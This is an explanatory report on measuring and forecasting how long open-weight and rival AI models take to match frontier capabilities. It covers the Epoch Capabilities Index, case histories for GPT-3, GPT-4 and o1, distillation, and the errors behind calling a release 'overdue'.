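# Forecasting how soon AI capabilities spread, and why people misjudge the time between AI releases

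## What is being forecast, and where a judgement of "overdue" can go wrong

AI laboratories release new models every few weeks to several months, and occasionally one of these models can do something no earlier model could. Other developers then try to match it, and government institutes, research groups and bloggers publish estimates of how long that takes. People also make a looser kind of forecast when they say that a rival's matching model, or a laboratory's own next model, is overdue.

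### Frontier models, open weights and the lag

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest measured capability on a given date. Most frontier models are closed, which means users send requests to the developer's service but never get a copy of the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that users can remove the safeguards and that the developer cannot recall the copies.

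Replication means that another developer's model reaches the capability of an earlier one, whether or not by the same method. The second developer may work out the technique independently, follow published research, or train its model on the earlier model's outputs (distillation). When the replicating model is open-weight, anyone with suitable hardware can immediately use a capability that only a few companies had before, which is why so many of the measurements concern open-weight models.

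The lag is the time between the first model to reach a capability level and the first model from a stated later group to reach it. The group might be open-weight models, Chinese models, or a single firm's models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives an example that shows how easily the figure can change. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 4 November 2026 with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. On 3 December, Raschka put the same model 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. The 64 days are a lag, which is fixed on the day of release. The 93 days are a backward-looking gap, the time since the frontier first reached the follower's current level, which grows every day until the follower releases a better model.

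Forecasting when a rival will catch up requires a different quantity, the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) draws this distinction in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and notes that people who speak of "the gap" usually mean the backward-looking one, since the other requires a forecast. The two can differ widely. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind the American frontier by the backward-looking measure. On scaling01's trend line, Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview until 11 months after its launch.

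Even the starting date of a lag is a choice. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and Anthropic launched the model on 7 April for selected partners only. scaling01 estimates that Claude Fable 5, released publicly in June, has almost the same general capability. A rival that matches this level has a lag up to fifteen weeks longer if the count starts in February rather than June. This comparison is rough because the February version may have differed from the one launched in April, and Mythos Preview's score is converted from Anthropic's own scale. Raschka counts only publicly available models, and adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

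### Who wants to know

Computer security is the clearest case. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated software exploits from start to finish by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic expected the ability to spread to other models and wanted defenders to have a head start in finding and repairing weaknesses. By 29 September, Fasano and colleagues were writing that similarly capable models "have now arrived". A plan like this depends on an accurate estimate of how long the ability will take to spread. At the time of the launch Alex Stamos, an executive at the security firm Corridor, gave an estimate of "something like six months" before open-weight models came into play, in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s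 new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. AISI describes the same window as preparation time for defenders.

Governments have reason to forecast the lag, but they can also try to change it. A rule that restricts access to one company's model achieves little if an open-weight model will match it within weeks, and rather more if the wait is a year. Export controls on chips are meant to lengthen the lag. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that tighter American rules on renting out computing power, together with new defences against distillation, could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind, up from three to six. This is a trade-press projection, and nobody has measured the effect yet. scaling01 expresses the strategic worry that the time one country needs to match another's capabilities "changes who controls the future".

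*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fear among investors that open models will stay close enough to the best closed models, at a fraction of the cost, to turn models into a commodity and ruin the leading laboratories' margins.

Cloutier and colleagues also warn against a common confusion in this debate, between the spread of a capability among developers and its spread among users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that, by Raschka's count, trailed the first closed model at its level by 130 days. Yet, they write, "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". The phrase is surely too strong, but adoption can be slow even when replication is quick, because it depends on prices, reliability and how quickly firms rearrange their work. The forecasts discussed here concern spread among developers,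 meaning how soon a second or a tenth organisation can offer a model as capable as the first. Figures on how many people or companies use AI do not measure that.

### Benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

We can only say that one model has matched another if both have been measured, usually with a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For example, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI tests visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photographs from three builds of IKEA furniture. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, scores on it rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

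That speed makes it hard to keep a long record. Once the good models all score near 100%, a benchmark can no longer separate them, and Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to reach this point, called saturation, within one to three years. A test that separated the models of 2023 is therefore of little use for comparing those of 2026. To address this, Epoch's researchers use many benchmarks to estimate a single capability score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index used 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model earns a high score by doing well on the hard benchmarks.

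The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. If some students took both papers, their results show which paper was harder, and the examiners can then put everybody on one scale. Epoch treats models as the students and benchmarks as the papers; the technical paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), sets out the approach. Each model $m$ gets a capability $C_m$. Each benchmark $b$ gets a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and the expected score is

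$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, raising a model's ECI from 140 to 150 should raise its score from 25% to 72%. On WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, the same improvement should raise the score only from 39% to 59%. A steep benchmark distinguishes well between models of similar capability but saturates soon. Epoch's researchers choose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the observed scores. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so the index has no built-in assumption about how far apart in time two models should be.

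The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and warns that a score, like an IQ score, is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Forecasters can convert points into time using the pace of the frontier, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a five-point difference corresponds to about four months of progress.

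Small errors in the index therefore become large errors in time. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model had no ECI because Epoch requires results on at least four benchmarks. scaling01 first estimated 158.3 by converting from another index, then 155.5 once some of the benchmark results were available. That 2.8-point revision equals more than two months of frontier progress.

Epoch AI publishes a range around each score, so whether one model has "matched" another depends on the definition used. In its May 2026 data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, with a range of 148 to 159 that includes GPT-5's score of 150. Under Epoch's main rule, a follower has caught up once the leader is no longer significantly better, and open-weight models trailed by an average of four months in early 2026. If the follower must have a strictly higher score, the average lag is six months.

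Apart from statistical error, benchmark scores can misrepresent what a model can do. Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make the measured gap too small. A highly specialised model may be excellent in its own field but get a low ECI. A follower can also match the leader in coding long before it does so in mathematics or security.

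### What goes into "overdue"

People use the word both of a rival's answer and of a laboratory's next model, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did of GPT-5. In either case the judgement rests on three things, which the speaker seldom states:

1. the time believed to have passed since the last release;
2. the interval thought normal;
3. the rule that turns the two into a probability that the event will come soon.

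An invented case shows how each can go wrong. A laboratory releases a model on 1 January, and by 1 July no rival has matched it. Past matches came equally often in each month from the fifth to the twelfth after release. Six months remain in that range, all equally likely, so the chance of a match in July is one in six, or 17%.

Anna misremembers the release as nine months ago. That leaves only three possible months, so she puts the chance at one in three. Ben has the date right, but he has read mostly about the quick cases and believes that matches come between the fifth and eighth months, so he puts the chance at one in two. Carla has both the date and the range right, but she divides the six months waited by the average of eight and a half and mistakes the result, 71%, for the probability.

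The errors can also combine. Somebody with Anna's date and Ben's range believes that nine months have passed and that it never takes more than eight. That leaves nothing to calculate, so they would naturally say "overdue", although July is not unusual on the true figures. Mistakes can also make the estimate too low. A person who remembers the release as only four months old would put the chance at one in eight.

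The evidence is strongest on the normal interval. It includes benchmark measurements across many models and case histories of how long rivals took to match particular ones, but it still leaves room for disagreement. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier on benchmarks that CAISI had fixed in advance, some of them non-public. On DeepSeek's own reported results, the same model was level with systems about two months old. Someone who saw only DeepSeek's figures would have the same problem as Ben.

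A forecast made by extrapolation also depends on which benchmarks are used. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended the shrinking gap on the popular Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index until it reached zero on the date in the title. He did not trust the result, and his doubt was supported when he repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks and the average gap stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December itself, Raschka used a related index and found the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

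The relevant work on the rule is probability theory and studies of how forecasters handle dates, durations and rates of growth. In the invented case, the chance of a match rises with each month of waiting because the range has a firm upper limit. Real lags have no guaranteed upper limit. If a rival were equally likely to succeed in any month, however many had already passed, six months without a match would not make one more likely in the seventh.

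There is little direct evidence about how much time people believe has passed since an AI release. No known experiment has asked people when GPT-4 or o1 came out and compared their answers with the actual dates. Psychologists have run many such experiments with other public events, and commentators have made dated statements about AI releases that anyone can check. The experiments can show which errors people tend to make when dating news events, but applying them to AI releases is an inference. The statements are about AI, but they come from a few vocal people. When one of them wrongly calls a release "overdue", readers can't tell whether that person misjudged the date of the last release, the normal interval between releases or the odds of a new one.

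## Case histories: how long rivals took to match GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. The most detailed account of how other developers caught up is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies that Ben Cottier wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in 2022. It examines nine models, including GPT-3, using public sources and interviews or emails with about 30 experts. Cottier warns that much of his data is highly uncertain, with estimates that often span a factor of ten. The uncertainty is mainly about costs and causes, and the dates are firmer.

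### GPT-3

It took seven months for somebody to produce a better model than GPT-3. DeepMind, Google's London-based laboratory, dates its Gopher model to December 2020. An equally good model that outsiders could obtain took 23 months, until Meta released OPT-175B, an explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3, in May 2022. (Subtracting the calendar months gives 24, but OpenAI's paper came out at the end of May and Meta's at the beginning.)

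Cottier treated two models as "equally good" if their performance on the same benchmarks differed by no more than 2%. OPT-175B was on average about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on the 14 benchmarks with results for both, so it qualified, but a 1% threshold would have excluded it. Cottier calls the threshold somewhat arbitrary and says he chose it partly because Meta's own paper had described the two models as comparable.

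The lag also depends on what counts as "open". Meta gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, which Cottier estimated could be hundreds to thousands of people. In mid-November 2022 he was 90% confident that anyone on the internet still couldn't immediately download a model uncontroversially better than GPT-3. By that stricter definition, the lag had not ended after 29 months. Statisticians call such an interval censored, because they know its minimum length but not its final one.

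### GPT-4, o1 and Claude Opus 4.5

Epoch AI publishes release dates alongside its ECI scores, so anyone can make the same count for later models. OpenAI's GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 and led the index for roughly a year, more than three times as long as any model since. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus then passed it by one point. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B became the first open-weight model to pass GPT-4, 16 months after GPT-4 came out.

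A small change in the test would move that second date. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2-72B came within half a point of GPT-4 more than six weeks before Llama 3.1 405B appeared, a gap much smaller than Epoch's 12-point range for GPT-4's score. Epoch also rates OpenAI's June 2023 update of GPT-4 four points below the March original, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3-70B had already passed that update in April 2024.

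OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, works through a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released a preview in September 2024 and the full model in December. DeepSeek's R1 appeared 130 days (4.3 months) after the preview and has a higher ECI. But Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, say that open models took 8.5 months to catch up with o1. They used benchmarks such as AIME, a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult specialist questions. The first R1 trailed o1 by 12.1 points on their combined score, and DeepSeek did not close the gap until it released an update, R1-0528, on 28 May 2025.

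Their figure of 8.5 months counts from the release of the preview. Counting from the release of the full o1 to the same R1 update, R1-0528, gives 5.3 months. R1-0528 scores 0.7 points below the full o1 on the ECI, and the first open-weight model to pass the full o1 on that index was an Alibaba Qwen3 model in July 2025, after 7.2 months. There are therefore at least four defensible estimates of how long it took to match o1, ranging from 4.3 to 8.5 months.

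Cloutier and colleagues extend the series into 2026 and compare three eras: early scaling (2022 to 2024), reasoning (2024 to 2025) and the current agentic era, in which models carry out long tasks such as programming or research with software tools. Because old benchmarks saturate, they chose a new set for each era and combined the results into one composite score. In the agentic era, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in about six.

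The table recomputes the intervals from the dates, taking a month as 30.44 days. For GPT-3 it gives months only.

| Start | End | Test of equality | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | Gopher trained, December 2020 | Better overall, in Cottier's judgement | 7 months |
| GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | Gopher paper, December 2021 | Same | 19 months |
| GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | Within 2% on 14 benchmarks; weights available on application | 23 months |
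| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, 4 March 2024 | Higher ECI, any developer | 356 days (11.7 months) |
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, 23 July 2024 | Higher ECI, open weights | 497 days (16.3 months) |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | Higher ECI, open weights | 130 days (4.3 months) |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 | Composite of reasoning benchmarks, open weights | 258 days (8.5 months) |
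| Full o1, 17 December 2024 | Qwen3-235B update, 25 July 2025 | Higher ECI, open weights | 220 days (7.2 months) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | Composite of agentic benchmarks, open weights | 147 days (4.8 months) |
| GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | GLM-5.2, 16 June 2026 | Same | 187 days (6.1 months) |

From these cases Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era. The lags have shortened since GPT-4, and 4.8 months is close to the averages across many models, such as the 4.4 months that the non-profit Mozilla calculated, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The evidence for halving is weaker, because three eras provide only two ratios to test it. A drop from 8.5 months to 4.8 is nearly a halving, but a drop from 8.5 to 6.1 is a cut of less than a third.

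The choice of starting model matters just as much. Claude Opus 4.5 never topped the ECI, because GPT-5 had scored slightly higher in August 2025. Kimi K2.6 came 8.4 months after GPT-5. Cloutier and colleagues start the era with Opus 4.5 because most experts date it from that model, which was unusually reliable in use. GPT-5.2 did better on their own benchmarks. Their choice is sensible for anyone interested in coding agents, but it means the 4.8 months is only the time taken to match one admired product.

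They also report that frontier releases came 120 days apart on average in the reasoning era and 51 days apart in the agentic era. An open model that took 8.5 months to match a frontier model was therefore about two releases behind, while one that takes 4.8 months is nearly three behind. By this crude count, followers now match a given model sooner, but leaders release more models in the meantime.

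### Which dates start and stop the clock

The seven-month lag for Gopher is measured from GPT-3's publication to Gopher's completion. DeepMind kept the finished model private for about a year, so the lag between the two publications is 19 months. Cottier estimates that the GPT-3 paper came out four months later than necessary and the Gopher paper nine months later than necessary, partly because both developers wanted to delay wide access to a powerful model. The lag between the models' completion dates is also longer than seven months, because OpenAI finished GPT-3 before publishing its paper.

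Training dates are better for counting how many laboratories have a capability, while release dates show when outsiders could use it. Outsiders usually learn the training dates late or never. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, 218 days before releasing it. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B 23.5 months after that training ended, compared with 16.3 months after GPT-4's release. The longer figure overstates the gap between the companies, since Meta must also have finished its model some time before releasing it.

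When a developer holds back a finished model, the public lag can shrink, because it is counted from the release date and rivals keep working in the meantime. Some readers suspect that longer safety testing at Anthropic and OpenAI explains the short lags of 2026, but Cloutier and colleagues reply that long delays are not new. Even if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public 114 days later, in June, after about half the delay of GPT-4.

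Anthropic had also used Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before the April launch, according to the dates in *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for the model. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the blogger thezvi says one can argue that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the frontier, but only by counting from public release and ignoring the Mythos class.

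The measured lag also depends on whether you count from a model's announcement or its release. Epoch AI lists 20 December 2024 as the publication date of OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, but 16 April 2025 as the release date of the version it scored. Counting from the announcement makes the lag almost four months longer.

### What shortens or lengthens a lag

Sometimes rivals mainly lack the knowledge that an approach is worth the money. According to Cottier, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build something like GPT-3 in 2020, but they hadn't appreciated how useful such a model would be or how predictably language models improve with size. GPT-3 demonstrated both. Google's research division still took an estimated 18 months to surpass it with a model called PaLM. Cottier attributes the delay to a lack of interest in scaling rather than a lack of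 ability.

His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work by six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. He couldn't tell how much of the speedup came from the paper, from inside knowledge or from the excitement after people began sharing demonstrations. Geoffrey Irving, one of Gopher's developers, told him that DeepMind began scaling up language models soon after October 2019, before GPT-3 was published, and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push".

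Published technical details also help, though they save less time. OpenAI disclosed GPT-3's hyperparameters, the settings that govern a training run. Cottier estimates that such disclosure saves a replicator about 8% of the computing cost, and that it saved EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, about a month on a smaller model. Well-staffed rivals can fill gaps in the published record quickly. The lack of ready-made training code delayed Meta by only two weeks, compared with about two months for EleutherAI.

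Most of GPT-3's early rivals came from what Cottier calls incremental research, in which a developer makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result. He found nine such models before OPT-175B, and none of their developers made the weights widely available. Developers built on one another's papers, datasets and software tools, so others could reproduce a model's capability even if the company that built it kept the model closed.

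Cottier identifies computing power, ahead of expertise, as the main obstacle to matching GPT-3 for organisations outside the leading laboratories. He estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost OpenAI $12 million, while OPT-175B's cost Meta $1.7 million two years later. Much of the saving came from newer chips, which were up to six times more efficient. As costs fall, smaller organisations can eventually afford to reproduce an old capability, even if they learn nothing new about the method.

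The current frontier is much more expensive. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete, and notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. It mainly argues that a shortcut can make up for having less compute only if it helps poorer laboratories much more than richer ones. Copying ideas mostly doesn't, because richer laboratories can copy too, especially from open models and academic papers.

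Copying also takes time. Even a rival that understood a new model's methods on the day of release would have to start a new training run, which the essay supposes might take three months. Most rivals must also work out which of their guesses about the method are right. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they still have to do the research even when they borrow ideas.

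Knowing the outline of a method can be enough for rivals to come close to matching it. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, before DeepMind had published the full method, a small academic team that knew only the general design built a partial match, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80% on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and Epoch AI estimates that it used roughly half the training compute. Several laboratories likewise followed o1 with reasoning models within months. DeepSeek may have used a tenth of o1's training compute for R1, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

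Compute alone doesn't determine the order in which companies catch up. When Raschka measured the backward-looking gaps on 3 December 2026, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier, nearly twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon has plenty of data centres, although its total capacity is weak evidence of how much compute it gave Ergo.

**Staff movement.** Researchers who change employers take unpublished know-how to their new ones. Epoch AI mentions moves from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. But people also move to the best-funded laboratories. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Epoch doesn't estimate how many months a hire saves a rival.

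The same essay repeats a rumour that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February 2025, 165 days after o1-preview. If the rumour is true, working out the basic technique took less than a tenth of that time.

Of the shortcuts it considers, Epoch finds distillation the most convincing explanation of how labs with little compute keep up. In strict distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" model assigns to every possible output, but outsiders usually have only the teacher's finished answers to train on. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers.

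Distillation uses fairly little text. DeepSeek distilled R1 into other models with about four billion tokens (word fragments). MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude, if Anthropic's accusation is correct and each exchange averaged about 10,000 tokens. However, the size of the model being trained limits how much it can learn. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

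Epoch calls this and similar evidence patchy, but tentatively guesses from it that distillation can cut the compute needed to approach the frontier severalfold, though not tenfold. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than in general use. Strong reasoning usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model improves through trial and error, and a rival still has to build the system for that training itself.

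Distillation also makes the leader's release policy more important. Rivals can't collect a model's answers until they can use it, so a laboratory delays rivals by reserving its best model for selected customers. Restricting access helps the laboratory much less if rivals only need to know that something is possible.

### Why the cases cannot separate these causes

Cottier estimated that the GPT-3 paper saved DeepMind between one and 18 months. The interval is wide because he had to imagine what DeepMind would have done without the paper, and the record offers little evidence about that. The later cases are no easier to interpret. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning methods became public, many people came to suspect that developers were distilling stronger models, and leading laboratories began releasing models much more often. Any of these changes could have shortened the measured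 lag, and there are too few cases to tell how much each contributed.

Case histories also tend to leave out models that nobody has matched yet, because their lag can't be measured. The table omits Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released six days before Claude Opus 4.5, for this reason. No open-weight model had passed Gemini 3 Pro in Epoch AI's mid-2026 scores, almost seven months after its release. GLM-5.2 had not passed GPT-5.2 on the ECI either, although it had on SemiAnalysis's benchmarks.

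## Benchmark measurements of how far open-weight models trail the frontier

Researchers can partly make up for the missing, unmatched models by comparing all open-weight models with the whole frontier at many dates or score levels and averaging the results. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, and their estimates of the 2026 gap range from just over one month to ten months. Much of the disagreement comes from how they define the gap and which benchmarks they use.

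### Two gaps from one interval

Let $F(t)$ be the highest score of any frontier model released by date $t$, and $O(t)$ the highest score of any open-weight model released by then. Write $T_F(c)$ for the date on which the frontier first passed a score $c$, and $T_O(c)$ for the date on which open-weight models first passed it. Then

$$\text{backward}(t) = t - T_F(O(t)), \qquad \text{forward}(t) = T_O(F(t)) - t.$$

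Anyone can look up $T_F(O(t))$, the date when the frontier passed today's best open-weight score. $T_O(F(t))$, the date when an open-weight model passes today's frontier score, is usually still in the future.

The same pair of models can give both a forward-looking and a backward-looking gap. On several benchmarks, OpenAI's o1-preview was the first model to exceed certain scores, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was the first open-weight model to exceed them, 130 days later. A chart of the gap over time could plot those 130 days either at September 2024, as the forward-looking gap when o1-preview came out, or at 20 January 2025, as the backward-looking gap when R1 came out.

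The shape of the chart depends on whether each interval is dated by the closed model or by the open-weight model that later passed the same score. Suppose you draw the chart on 1 June 2026 and date each interval by the closed model. A score that the frontier first passed on 1 March can appear only if an open-weight model passed it within three months. The newest points are therefore all short, and the line falls towards zero at the right-hand edge whatever the true trend. Dating each interval by the open-weight model avoids this problem, but if open-weight developers stop improving, no new points appear, and the line stays where it was while the actual lag grows every day.

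Frontier scores also rise in steps, and a follower's score usually falls between two steps. scaling01 placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 between GPT-5.3-Codex, which was 161 days old when Moonshot announced K3, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which was 133 days old. This gives a range of 4.4 to 5.3 months, because counting from the weaker model overstates the gap and counting from the stronger one understates it. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend line to each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines, which gives 6.1 months for K3. A trend line uses more data, but it would hide a real break in the trend, and scaling01 concedes that this might be unfair to K3.

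The range of lag estimates widens when frontier releases are further apart. Kimi K2.6 scored between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on the ECI. When Kimi K2.6 came out, GPT-5 was 8.4 months old and Gemini 3 Pro was 5.0 months old, so two people using the same scores could disagree by more than three months about how far behind Kimi K2.6 was.

### Epoch's day-by-day method

Epoch AI published its main estimate in May 2026. It covers the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May, and for each day the researchers went through three steps:

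1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI available by that day.
2. Look back through the models that have led the frontier, and find the last date on which the leader was not significantly better than this open-weight model.
3. Count the days since that date.

The published lag is the average of the daily counts.

The researchers used a bootstrap to define "significantly better". They drew a random sample of all the benchmark scores with replacement, refitted the whole index to it, and repeated this many times. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier frontier model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refitted indexes.

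The researchers always compare two models within the same refit, which matters because the models share much of their error. If a sample happens to contain several copies of one hard mathematics benchmark, the scores of all recent models may move together, and only the difference between two models shows which is ahead. For the same reason, the ranges that Epoch prints around the scores can mislead. Kimi K2.6's range of 148 to 159 overlaps heavily with Gemini 3 Pro's range of 151 to 161, but the overlap doesn't show how often K2.6 would score higher than Gemini 3 Pro within the same refit.

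The 5% rule shortens the measured lag, because a model that loses 94 out of 100 comparisons still counts as having caught up. Sparse data also tends to shorten it, because a follower with few benchmark results has a less certain score and is more likely to win a few comparisons against a better model.

Averaging the gap over days raises the figure because it includes the wait between open-weight releases. If a model comes out three months behind the frontier and remains the best open-weight model for ten weeks, it trails by an average of a little over four months during that time.

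This method gives the four-month lag, while requiring a strictly higher score gives six months. The researchers also measured the gap in scores between the two groups, which doesn't depend on how catching up is defined. It averaged 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

The points provide a rough check on the months. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI gives for the frontier, 8 points come to

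$$\frac{8}{14} \times 12 \approx 6.9 \text{ months}.$$

The eight-point gap equals about 6.9 months of progress at 14 points a year, or 6.4 months at 15. Both results are much closer to the stricter figure of six months than to the headline figure of four. Four months of progress at 14 points a year is less than five points, so the 5% rule leaves more than three of the eight points uncounted. At the same rate, the 90% interval converts to about 6 to 9.4 months.

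Epoch's researchers compare the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 8.5 months apart. That interval is longer than the four-month and six-to-seven-month estimates, partly because it starts when GPT-5 was released, not when another model overtook it. On Epoch's data, six to seven months seems a better estimate than four of how long ago the frontier reached the level of the best open-weight model. The four-month figure measures only how far back one must go to find a frontier model that the evidence cannot separate from the open-weight one.

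### A clock at every score level

A composite index can hide differences between benchmarks. Another 2026 analysis kept its 17 benchmarks separate and measured the time from when a closed model first passed a score threshold to when an open-weight model passed the same one. It usually set thresholds at every 5% of the score and produced about 110 intervals.

Few benchmarks have results for every important model, and if the first model to cross a threshold was never tested, the recorded date is too late. The analysts had Claude Opus 4.7 examine each threshold and reject the interval if a missing model would probably have changed it much. They overruled Claude several times, always to accept an interval it had rejected. They counted each pair of models only once per benchmark, even if it accounted for several thresholds.

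Open-weight models trailed the frontier by about four to six months on nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can obtain, and by eight to ten months on eight private ones, whose questions the organisers keep back. In both groups, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and grew afterwards. The two groups share no benchmarks, so the growth is less likely to be an accident of one test, although many of the same models appear in both.

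The most likely explanation for the difference is that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to well-known tests, either by training on very similar problems or by failing to remove test questions from their training data. Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. The contrast between CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek's own figures fits this pattern.

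But some of the gap measured on private benchmarks may not be real. To protect their questions, organisers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data. Subtle hosting faults can lower the scores and are hard to rule out. Closed developers have also had advantages on some private tests. OpenAI had access to material from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and organisers of the ARC-AGI puzzles have had to send questions to closed models through their developers' services. If either raised closed models' scores, those models would have crossed the thresholds too early, making the gap look longer than it is.

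The analysis also has a winner's-curse bias. Benchmark scores depend partly on luck, so the first model to score above 50% would tend to score lower on a second attempt. The more models from a group an organiser tests, the sooner one is likely to pass 50% by luck. Organisers usually test more closed models than open-weight ones, so the closed models' crossing dates are probably a little too early. Nobody has corrected the estimates for this.

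The scores also came from several sources. Epoch ran three of the public benchmarks itself under fixed conditions, and the organisers of SimpleBench, WeirdML and METR's task-length tests each ran all the models on their own benchmark. For several older public benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, model developers reported most of the scores themselves. Much of the evidence for 2023 and 2024 comes from these older benchmarks, so the early part of the trend is less reliable than the recent part.

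The threshold method also tends to give longer lags than Epoch's, even on identical data, because it measures how long each gap lasted before an open-weight model closed it, rather than the age of the frontier model that the open-weight model now equals. Suppose closed models pass 40% on a benchmark in January, 45% in April and 50% in June, and an open-weight model that scores 52% comes out in September. The three thresholds give lags of eight, five and three months, an average of 5.3, but the new model is at most three months behind. For the same reason, one of the real data points gives Kimi K2.5 a ten-month lag on ARC-AGI-2, although the model was less than ten months behind on that benchmark. This difference in method explains part of the gap between the threshold method's estimate of eight to ten months and Epoch's estimate of four.

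### How the estimate moved from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the frontier. At the start of 2025 the gap was still large on the individual tests Epoch AI was tracking. OpenAI's o1 beat Microsoft's Phi-4, the best open model in that comparison, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by 29 points on hard competition mathematics.

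In October 2025 Epoch AI used the ECI to measure the lag for the first time, and found an average of about three months for January 2023 to October 2025 (3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3). This period includes the one for which the earlier estimate had been a year. Since the actual lag in that earlier period can't have changed, the lower estimate must come from the new method and the later months added to the average.

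This is partly because both the October analysis and the later one treated a follower as having caught up once the difference in scores was no longer statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2 therefore counted as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. If a higher score were required, the first open-weight model to catch up would be Llama 3.1 405B, after 16 months.

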